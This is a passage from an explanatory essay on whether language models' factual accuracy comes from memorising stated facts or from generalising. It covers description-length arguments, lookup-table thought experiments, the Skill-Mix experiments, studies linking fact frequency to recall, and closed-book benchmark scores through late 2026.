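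The 50 million comparisons follow from 10,000 latitudes and the rule that the city with the larger latitude, counting south as negative, is further north. There are 180,000 possible latitudes at a precision of a thousandth of a degree, so each takes 17.5 bits and the whole list takes 175,000. Several hundred pairs would probably tie at this precision and need another decimal place. Storing only the order of the cities takes fewer bits. There are 10,000! possible orders (10,000 × 9,999 × ... × 1), so specifying one takes log₂ 10,000! ≈ 118,000 bits, about 1/420 of the 50 million bits needed to store every comparison separately.

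Counting independent *statements* instead of bits would be misleading here. Once the cities are in order, the 9,999 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others, because if A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C. But each of these comparisons takes more than one yes-or-no answer to specify, because one has to say which city comes next. That takes almost 12 bits on average, so the total is again 118,000 bits.

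A table of sums would take about 34 bits per answer, or 345 exabytes in total (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A program for column addition, the method children learn at school, replaces the whole table and needs a few thousand bits at most. It adds the digits from right to left and carries a one whenever a column reaches ten.

Neural networks can store the method compactly too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs an open contest to build the smallest transformer, the type of network used in most language models, that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. An entry must add at least 99% of 10,000 test pairs correctly, producing each answer one token at a time with no addition-specific code outside the network. By April 2026 the smallest trained network on the contest's list had 62 parameters, and another, whose weights a person had set by hand, had 10. Both got every test pair right.

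Even at 64 bits each, 62 parameters hold fewer than 4,000 bits. The parameter count somewhat understates what the network contains, because its designers also built knowledge of the task into its layout. A network with a perfect score on 10,000 random pairs could also still have an error rate of up to about 0.03%. But 62 numbers cannot contain a table of the sums, so the network must calculate them.

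There is no such shortcut for the birth dates. Like the harbour master's, each date takes 14.4 bits if it could be any day in a 60-year range, so 10,000 of them take 144,000 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi give a simple proof that almost no random list has a much shorter description. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each can print at most one list, so there are too few short programs to print most of the possible lists. The chance that a random list can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list itself is less than one in a million.

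The exact figures are approximate. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, though only by a constant that is the same for every string, and no algorithm can compute it in general. We can only find upper estimates, for instance by running a compression program. This imprecision doesn't change the fact that the sums need far fewer bits than the birth dates, even though there are 8 quadrillion times as many sums.

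### What each sort of truth demands

Truths fall into three groups according to what a system needs to get them right. Some are arbitrary, some follow from a short rule, and the rest can be derived only with long work.

For arbitrary facts, the system needs a source that states the fact and room to store it. To bound errors on facts seen only once in training, Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts as those where the correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Neither the answers to other questions nor extra computation can then help a model find the correct answer. Any accuracy on these facts beyond lucky guesses must therefore come from memorisation.

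To derive a truth from a short rule, a model needs the rule, the facts it applies to and the ability to carry it out. For a sum, the question supplies the numbers. To compare the latitudes of two cities, the model must already know them, and they are largely arbitrary. A model that knew the latitudes of half the cities could calculate only about a quarter of the comparisons, because each one needs both latitudes, though one is often enough if it is near a pole. A single answer therefore often depends on both memorised facts and derivation.

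Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no *statistical* reason for a language model to make errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, though it may make them for other reasons. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The rule for counting letters is very short, but the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. A short description shows that a rule contains little information, but a particular model may still not have learned the rule or be able to apply it.

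Hard theorems are an extreme example of truths that take a lot of work to establish. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A program that worked through every possible proof from the axioms of mathematics would eventually reach a proof of it, so the theorem adds almost nothing to the description length of the axioms. Mathematicians nevertheless took more than 350 years to prove it. A language model that correctly labels the theorem true almost certainly learned that label from a document, and the label takes only one bit to store once the theorem's statement is given.

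Ordinary description length misses this difference because it puts no limit on how long the program may run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a limit. Among all programs P that run within a given time, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E is the average over possible data. The first term measures the structure that a learner with this much time can use, which they call *epiplexity*. The second measures what still looks random to that learner.

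Finzi and colleagues' clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number into a long sequence that looks random. The program and the secret number together form a short description of the sequence. Yet the researchers prove that the sequence contains almost as much randomness as coin tosses for any observer who lacks the secret number and has only a practical amount of computing time (formally, time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length). The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. If a registry had invented its birth dates with such a generator, the dates could in principle be derived, but a language model would have to memorise them like real ones.

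Limits on computing time can also force a learner to store more structure than the rules contain. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but working it out directly would usually take far too long. AlphaZero instead learned a large network that recognises promising moves. Finzi and colleagues point out that a network's raw size overstates how much information it holds, but AlphaZero still seems to have learned more than a trivial amount.

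A model therefore has to learn much less than the full list of truths, though it may have to learn more than the shortest description when the derivations are long. The derivations are easy for the capitals, latitudes and sums, so the shortest description is a reasonable guide to how much a model must learn about them.

Memorisation could be enough for some kinds of proposition. A model could in principle memorise every arbitrary fact that its corpus states. It could also memorise that a theorem is true if somebody has proved it and written about it, which is much easier than finding the proof. It could even store all 50 million city comparisons in about 6 MB, but most of them aren't stated anywhere for it to memorise. There are too many sums to state or store.

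### Independence comes in degrees

Someone might object that few real facts are strictly arbitrary. A surname is evidence of nationality, a first name is evidence of age, and a capital is often its country's largest city. Kalai and Vempala's proof does not require complete independence. It allows facts to rule one another out (one person can't eat lunch in 1,000 places on the same day), as long as no fact missing from the training data is far more probable than the average one.

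The objection is correct, but we can keep the distinction by using a finer measure. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) quotes Kolmogorov's remark that in practice we are mainly interested in how much one object conveys about another. He measures this with conditional description length, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. The difference K(x) − K(x | y) is the number of bits that y saves in describing x. If the difference is close to zero, x and y are independent, and if it is close to K(x), x is derivable from y, but most pairs of facts lie somewhere in between.

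The capitals are a simple example. Specifying them from among 10,000 cities took 2,600 bits. Someone who already has a list of the 195 capitals, but does not know which belongs to which country, needs only about 1,200 bits to match them. The list therefore provides more than half of the information, even though it contains no capital–country pairs.

The same reasoning applies to surnames. If 195 nationalities are equally likely, it takes 7.6 bits to specify a person's nationality. Suppose a surname makes one nationality 70% likely and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the others. Specifying the nationality then takes 3.2 bits on average, so the surname supplies 4.4 bits. A model that has learned the association would get the nationality right for 70% of people with such surnames, although more than two fifths of the information is still missing.

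Birth dates are much more arbitrary. If a first name narrowed the range from 60 years to 20, it would save only 1.6 of the 14.4 bits. A correct birth date is therefore strong evidence that the model has stored it, whereas the model may infer a correct nationality more from the surname than from any document about the person.

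## Does a corpus too small to state every truth show that models generalise?

According to the argument from size, a language model's accuracy must come from generalisation, because there are more truths than documented statements. Philosophers and computer scientists reasoned similarly about conversation machines long before language models could answer many factual questions. Their reasoning was stronger, because a judge could ask those machines anything.

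### Machines that answer from a list

In 1981, Ned Block imagined Blockhead, a lookup table that replies in conversation as his aunt Bertha would have. He wanted to show that a machine could talk like an intelligent person without being intelligent, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that no machine could pass a Turing test by looking up its replies in a stored list. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The list would need an entry for everything the judge might type, so it would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Suppose, conservatively, that any of ten words could sensibly come next at each point in the judge's message. After 80 words, which take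 about half a minute to say, there are 10⁸⁰ possible messages, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that keeps up a longer conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up replies.

This depends on the judge being free to type anything. If the judge had to choose from 1,000 published questions, a list of 1,000 replies would be enough, however many other questions there are.

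Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related point about language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and then impersonates one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander describes an attacking bear and asks for help, because it has never connected words with things. They wrote that a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs (quoted in Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*). They meant this as a reason to expect failure, since no system can store infinitely many pairs.

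People who are impressed by language models now start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that no system can store infinitely many replies, but the models reply well anyway, so they must be generalising. Both sides can accept the premise, but they disagree about whether models succeed on inputs unlike anything in their training text, and counting possible inputs can't settle that.

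### What a lookup table cannot do

Yetman, a philosopher, argues more carefully against the view that language models are lookup tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a system that has learned to multiply does. So if a language model responds correctly to inputs that are not on any list it could have learned, it is not *only* a lookup table.

This argument is valid, and it doesn't need infinitely many inputs. Success on a few problems just beyond the table, such as 13 × 12, would be enough. The evidence has to come from experiments, and Yetman describes two, one of which used a model trained on transcripts of a board game.

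Patel and Pavlick tested whether a language model could name colours it had not been shown. They gave it 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from a different part. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were scrambled at random. Because the model might have read the real pairs on the web, the researchers also shifted all the pairs systematically, so that every code had a different name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model still scored 36%. A memorised list of real colour codes would not have helped it, so it must have used the pattern in the examples. However, the shifted pairs were invented and the examples were in the prompt, so this is evidence that a model can generalise, but not that its factual accuracy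 comes from generalisation.

Even if a model does not answer by looking up training strings, it could still have memorised the facts they state. To rule that out, researchers must test it on a fact that the corpus does not state in any wording.

### A system that knows only what it has read

The argument from size omits this requirement. A student who has memorised an encyclopedia, but can infer nothing from it, will get full marks in a quiz based on that encyclopedia, however many truths it leaves out.

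Most factual questions are probably more like the quiz than like a random sample of truths. People ask about diseases, films, laws and famous people, and others have written about these things for the same reasons. The usual benchmarks are also biased towards documented facts.

A small model shows how large the effect can be. The Zipf curve used earlier gives a corpus with 9.6 billion distinct facts, in which 96 million appear at least 100 times. Imagine a system that remembers exactly those 96 million facts. It cannot add, compare or infer anything, and it leaves every other question blank. If people ask about each fact in proportion to how often the corpus states it, the system's score is the share of all factual statements that these 96 million facts account for:

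(ln 96,000,000 + 0.58) / (ln 9,600,000,000 + 0.58) = 18.96 / 23.56 ≈ 80%.

The same system gets very different scores when the questions come from elsewhere.

| How the questions are chosen | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|
| In proportion to how often the corpus states the fact | 80% |
| The same, except that one question in 20 is about an unstated truth | 76% |
| In proportion to the square root of how often the corpus states the fact | 10% |
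| All stated facts equally likely | 1% |
| All stated facts and all sums of two ten-digit numbers equally likely | About one in 840 billion |

The system therefore stores a negligible share of all truths but answers four out of five questions correctly. If every question were true-or-false, and the system guessed when it had no stored answer, it would score 90%.

The effect of unstated truths on a score can be written as

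accuracy = (1 − u) × c + u × g,

where u is the share of questions that ask for unstated truths, c is the accuracy on stated facts and g is the chance that a guess is right. The total number of truths does not appear in the formula. Adding another trillion truths to the world changes the score only if people start asking about them.

The imaginary system satisfies all three premises of the argument from size, if "accurate" means scoring well on the questions people ask, but the conclusion is false of it. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. This doesn't show that real language models work like the imaginary system. The threshold of 100 appearances and the Zipf curve are assumptions, and the table shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

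The argument from size is about why language models get facts right, so the evidence for it has to come from factual questions. People constantly give models other tasks that no document contains, such as finding a mistake in a program they have just written. Models often succeed, and it is hard to see how they could do so without generalising. But a system can generalise when it reads code and still rely on memory for the birthplaces of painters.

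### Sampling from combinations

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) count combinations of skills, where one skill might be working out what a pronoun refers to. They are interested in whether a model can use several skills together. A corpus may illustrate every skill many times, but it cannot illustrate every combination. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose eight skills from 10,000. Even if each token in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens began a new combination, the corpus would contain only one in 250 trillion of the possible combinations.

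Well-documented combinations are such a small share of all combinations that a system that could handle only those would score almost zero. If a model is competent on even 10% of all combinations, most of those it can handle must therefore be missing from its training text. This is a much better argument than the one from size.

Arora and Goyal derive such competence from a theory and do not measure the 10%. In the theory, they treat text as a collection of passages that each take several skills to understand, and they measure competence by adding multiple-choice questions to the passages. One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To say who feared violence, a reader must resolve the pronoun and know something about councillors and demonstrations.

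The theory then borrows an empirical scaling law, which relates a model's average prediction error on new text to its size and training data. With P parameters and D training tokens, the version they use is

error = 1.61 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.61 is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. Arora and Goyal assume that the rest, the *excess* error, closely tracks a model's mistakes on the multiple-choice questions. When both P and D grow tenfold, the excess error falls by about half.

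To see what this means for combinations, suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of passages, and a larger one on 5%. Now join the passages at random in pairs. The larger model makes a mistake on roughly 10% of the pairs, so it handles joined passages, and the pairs of skills they require, about as well as the smaller one handled single passages and single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four skills, and a third to groups of eight. (The skills in a group may come from different parts of a joined passage, so this is a weak sense of combining them.)

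Quanta Magazine reported that the theory suggests the largest models are not "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and others for systems that string words together without reference to meaning. The theory is limited as evidence about any particular model, though. It assumes that each passage draws its skills independently at random and, based on the scaling law, that models predict new text well. If new text mostly contains new combinations of skills, models that predict it well must already handle new combinations. The theory therefore partly assumes that models generalise, and its mathematics shows how far that generalisation extends.

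### The Skill-Mix bound

A direct test requires a model to produce combinations that its corpus is unlikely to contain. For *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. They drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. It wrote about a boastful duellist who called the fight a "dance with steel", compared his victory to an object falling to the ground and blamed any defeat on the uneven field. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four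 skills.

An answer earned one point for each skill, one for staying on the topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the length. The score that matters is αₖ, the share of combinations for which the model received every point. Its rival explanation is that the model was repeating combinations from its corpus, and Yu and colleagues worked out how many successes that could account for. Their calculation uses these quantities:

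- pₛ is the average share of short passages in the corpus that illustrate a given skill.
- pₜ is the average share of passages that are about a given topic.
- L is the number of sentences in the corpus, which stands in for the number of short passages.
- N and T are the numbers of skills and topics, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k skills from N.

If skills and topics occur independently, a passage contains a particular combination with probability pₛᵏ × pₜ. The corpus then has about pₛᵏ × pₜ × L examples of each combination on average. There are C(N, k) × T combinations, so the corpus contains at most

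M₁ = pₛᵏ × pₜ × L × C(N, k) × T

examples altogether. (If some skills are more common than others, the total is lower, so it is safe to use averages.) The number of combinations on which the model succeeds is

M₂ = αₖ × C(N, k) × T.

Now take the case most favourable to memorisation, in which every example in the corpus shows a different combination and the model succeeds on all of them. At least M₂ − M₁ of its successes are still new. They make up more than a third of all its successes if M₁ is less than two thirds of M₂. The factor C(N, k) × T appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

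αₖ > (3/2) × pₛᵏ × pₜ × L.

The case for generalisation rests on how rarely five particular skills occur together on a particular topic. The number of possible combinations doesn't contribute to that case, just as it is absent from the formula for accuracy. Once the researchers had removed the 17 most common skills, there were about 3 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. They estimated that their corpus had up to 50 billion sentences, which is enough to contain every combination 16 times.

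Yu and colleagues estimated the frequencies from RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They showed GPT-4 random three-sentence passages and asked whether each one illustrated a given skill or was about a given topic, taking the majority of 25 verdicts. With the common skills removed, they concluded that pₛ was at most 0.0144 and pₜ at most 0.0022. For five skills, the condition is then

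α₅ > 1.5 × 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.10.

The share of six-skill combinations that appear in the training corpus is only about 0.0015, because each extra skill makes a combination roughly 70 times rarer. GPT-4 scored 0.12 with five skills and 0.08 with six, and no other model tested in 2023 came close. On these figures, at least 42% of GPT-4's five-skill successes and almost 99% of its six-skill successes were new combinations.

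### How much weight the estimates can bear

The result for five skills is uncertain. Even if the 12% score came from 100 different combinations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the true rate could be below the required 10%. There may well have been fewer combinations, since the researchers apparently reused their original 100 and discarded those containing a common skill.

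Nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of GPT-4's corpus either, and the requirement rises in proportion to that size. The table compares GPT-4's scores under increasingly strict rules with the requirement for corpora of different sizes. The estimates of pₛ and pₜ apply to the strictest version of the test.

| | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary grading | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no credit for a skill that the text names | 24% | 19% |
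| GPT-4, common skills also removed | 12% | 8% |
| Required score, corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens | 10% | 0.15% |
| Required score, corpus of 2 trillion tokens | 17% | 0.25% |
| Required score, corpus of 15 trillion tokens | More than 100% | 1.8% |

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, give a threshold of 11% for five skills and a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. They omit the factor of 3/2 in the original condition, so a score above 11% implies only that some of the successes are new. GPT-4's 12% is barely above the threshold, and they acknowledge that it may have trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. With a corpus as large as Llama 3's, no score on five skills could satisfy the original condition. The result for six skills is much more secure, because at the estimated frequencies the corpus would have to exceed 60 trillion tokens before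 the requirement reached 8%.

The frequency estimates are a more serious weakness, because the calculation raises pₛ to the power k. If skills were twice as common as estimated, the requirement for six skills would be 64 times higher. Even for the smallest corpus in the table, it would be 9.4%, which is more than GPT-4 scored.

The independence of the skills is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues checked it for pairs of skills but not for larger groups, which require far more computation. Pairs can be independent when larger groups are not. If someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. In real text, a logic textbook may illustrate several fallacies on one page, and a satirical column may regularly combine metaphor, irony and bad arguments. If such writing makes groups of six skills 50 times more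 common than independence implies, most of the margin disappears.

The scores also depend on who grades the answers. Under ordinary grading, GPT-4 gave full marks to 36% of its own five-skill answers, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave full marks to 63% of them. Five researchers who marked a few answers by hand disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average, and they were less willing than the models to accept that a text made sense. Each score was also the best of three attempts, so it measures what GPT-4 could do but not how reliably.

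Zhao and colleagues later controlled part of the training data, which avoids some of these estimates. They further trained two small open models on 13,957 short texts by GPT-4, each illustrating one to three skills. Only literary and rhetorical skills appeared together in these texts. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and everyday physics, which the extra texts had illustrated only one at a time. On combinations of three of these skills, the rate of full marks rose from 4% to 37% for a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and from 8% to 49% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. Mistral also improved from 1% to 13% on five skills, although no text in its extra training had combined more than three.

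The models probably learned something general about combining skills. Some of these combinations might have appeared in their original corpora, but that would not explain why training on different skills improved their scores so much. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, did the grading instead of GPT-4, the scores were higher but showed the same pattern of improvement, so GPT-4's bias towards text like its own cannot fully explain the result.

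These experiments are good evidence that language models can compose text unlike anything in their corpora, but they don't measure factual accuracy, because the marking scheme gives no points for truth. The duellist doesn't exist, and his claims about the field are neither right nor wrong. A model could be very good at combining a metaphor with a syllogism and still state correctly only facts that its corpus repeats.

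### What a valid argument needs

The method of counting can be applied to facts, and it becomes simpler. Suppose that a tester chooses questions at random from a family of S truths, and that the corpus states at most C of them. A system that knows the stated answers and guesses the rest, with probability g of being right, can score at most

C/S + (1 − C/S) × g.

There are more than five million possible additions of two ten-digit numbers for every token in a 15-trillion-token corpus, so C/S is negligible, and the chance of guessing an answer is smaller still. A model that got 1% of randomly chosen additions right could have looked up or guessed only a tiny fraction of its correct answers. This test requires no estimate of how skills are spread through text, and a calculator can check the answers.

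Guessing raises a score more when there are few possible answers. Suppose the corpus states one million, or 2%, of the 50 million comparisons between the latitudes of 10,000 cities. A system that has stored these comparisons and guesses the rest at random scores 51%. A model would have to score clearly above 51% before we could conclude that it was deriving comparisons from something else it had learned.

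The argument from size can therefore be repaired by replacing the count of truths with a measurement:

1. No document in the corpus states the answers to a certain set of questions, in any wording.
2. A model answers some share of these questions correctly, without search or supplied documents.
3. Guessing would produce a clearly smaller share of correct answers.
4. Therefore some of the model's correct answers to these questions come from generalisation.

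The conclusion covers only questions of that kind. Success with sums does not reveal how a model answers questions about birth dates.

The first premise is often the hardest to establish. The corpora of most commercial models are secret, and searching an open corpus for the exact words of an answer will miss paraphrases, tables and translations. Researchers can choose a set of truths too large for any corpus to state, as with the sums. They can also train a model themselves and leave the answers out of its corpus, or invent facts that no earlier document could contain.

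The third premise needs a fair baseline for guessing. If most of the people in a test are American, a model can do well on nationality by always answering "American", so the baseline should be the score from always giving the most common answer rather than from choosing at random among 195 countries.

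## How well does a fact's frequency predict whether a model knows it?

If a language model gets facts right because its training corpus states them, it should do better on facts that more documents state. Researchers have found this pattern repeatedly. In one experiment, they retrained a model without the relevant documents, and it became much less accurate on common facts. But frequency is a poor predictor of whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, and it matters little for facts that a model can guess.

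### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used this proxy because no program can reliably find every sentence that states a given fact in hundreds of gigabytes of text. They then compared the counts for two standard sets of trivia and search-engine questions with the closed-book accuracy of models whose training text is public.

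The open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Model size mattered even for very common facts. When over 100,000 documents mentioned both, the 176-billion-parameter model was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

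Language models struggle with rare facts because they have trouble recalling them, not because the questions are harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues looked at people who had answered the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did language models when given the right paragraph.

The researchers also tested whether having more relevant documents causes the higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305 GB collection of web text. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did far worse on questions that had originally had many such documents. Accuracy changed little on questions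 that had few, because the original model had already got most of them wrong. The new model also had 30% fewer training steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

This experiment is strong evidence that the documents matter, but only some of the deleted documents stated the answers. In a sample of 300 that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% mentioned both names but did not help. The deletions may therefore have removed both statements of the answers and hints from which a model could have inferred them. The researchers also excluded questions with a count of zero because they assumed the software had missed something, so the study has no data on facts that the corpus never states.

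The counts also support the suspicion that benchmarks favour well-documented facts. The trivia questions were typically about facts with between 100 and 100,000 documents each.

### Popularity and the type of fact

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tried to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They then tested ten models on these questions.

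Models generally answered questions about more popular subjects more accurately, especially if the models were larger. The correlation between the logarithm of popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even a correlation of 0.4 means that popularity accounts for only about 16% of the variation in which answers are right. Popularity was measured by page views, which only roughly reflect how often a subject appears in a corpus, so the true influence of frequency may be larger.

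Increasing model size improved accuracy mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored only 19%.

The pattern also depended on the relation. Models were highly accurate on questions about which country something belongs to, with no clear trend by popularity. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in the names. When a relation had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Accuracy was low for occupations, authors and directors, and for larger models it depended strongly on popularity. We would expect these differences between relations if models memorise arbitrary facts and guess those they can partly work out.

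### Size and frequency in one formula

Both studies tested models that are now old. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models, most of them much newer, and combined size and frequency in a single formula. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references.

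An automated service searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with the records it found. The reference gained points for correct details and lost points for contradicted ones. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a measure of quality between 0 and 1.

Smith and colleagues did not have the models' training corpora. As a substitute for frequency, they took the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly literature. The counts ran from 32 for dropout prevention in rural areas to 8.6 million for energy. They fitted the formula to 16 models of known size, all of which use every parameter for every token:

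quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on a topic with a thousand. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it predicts 0.51 on the smaller topic.

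The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Smith and colleagues also report figures between 74% and 94% within individual families of models, such as Meta's Llama, but these are not directly comparable with the 60%. Their published averages give the same 94% for Llama and 74% for Mistral when size is the only predictor and each model's quality is averaged over all the topics. The same calculation gives 79% across all 16 models. Averaging removes the differences between topics, which are much of what the formula has to explain. Some of the families also had only three models, so a line could easily fit them well.

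Of the 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more literature, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models evidently recall less famous papers, and this difference between individual papers is hard to explain by the breadth of their topics.

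Very small models hardly recalled anything. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the best overall quality, 0.85. Its quality barely correlated with frequency across the 24 topics, but it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on dropout prevention in rural areas.

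Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the latter. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, which shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to rounding. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated further in 2022, calculating that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Both estimates assume that only the model's size changes.

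### Signal and noise

To explain their formula, Smith and colleagues suppose that a network represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A network has to store far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. When the network retrieves one fact, the others interfere with it slightly.

Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. Smith and colleagues treat this overlap as the level of noise. They assume that the signal for a fact grows as some power of its frequency, and that the network can recall the fact when the signal is stronger than the noise. More training documents strengthen the signal and more parameters reduce the noise, so a small model loses rare facts first.

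If frequencies also follow Zipf's law, the share of facts a model can recall should grow as a power of its size multiplied by a power of the topic's frequency. This argument does not predict an S-shaped curve. Smith and colleagues add one because a quality score cannot exceed 1, and they describe their formula as motivated by the theory, not derived from it. The data support the curve only modestly, because it explains 60% of the variation and a straight line in the logarithms of size and frequency explains 57%. Any theory in which both size and frequency help, with diminishing returns, would fit about as well.

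Another weakness is that the study measures frequency by the number of works on a topic, which is also the number of possible correct answers. Naming ten works on a topic with 32 is harder for a model than naming ten on climate change, even if its corpus mentions every work equally often. The study also covers only references in English, and references may not be typical of other facts. A co-founder of the checking service led the study, but the service agreed with 94% of human reviewers' ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real in that sample.

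Frequency may matter less once a model has been trained on enough text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. In 17 of the models, the more often people write about a country, the more likely the model was to give the real capital despite the false statement. This effect disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that training on 36 trillion tokens may have been enough to store even rarely mentioned countries firmly, or that their general word-frequency list does not match Qwen3's unpublished corpus. The first explanation is plausible for capitals, because even a small country's capital appears in a great many documents, but it would not apply to facts that appear in very few, such as a harbour master's birth date.

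### Closed-book scores in late 2026

Makers of factual benchmarks have repeatedly had to find harder questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, described older trivia sets as saturated and reported that leading models scored below 50% on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut these to 1,000 after finding wrong reference answers and an uneven choice of topics.

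AA-Omniscience is more useful for comparing recent models, because it separates wrong answers from refusals. Its main index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Readers can use these figures to work out how often a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused.

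| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 56% | 2% | 42% |

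The 2025 rows are calculated from figures in *AA-Omniscience*. The April rows combine index scores from Artificial Analysis with hallucination rates from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. The last row is less certain because it relies on a hallucination rate of 4.2% from a news site article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Artificial Analysis gives the model an index of 54 and lists no accuracy above 66% for it, so at most 12% of its answers were wrong.

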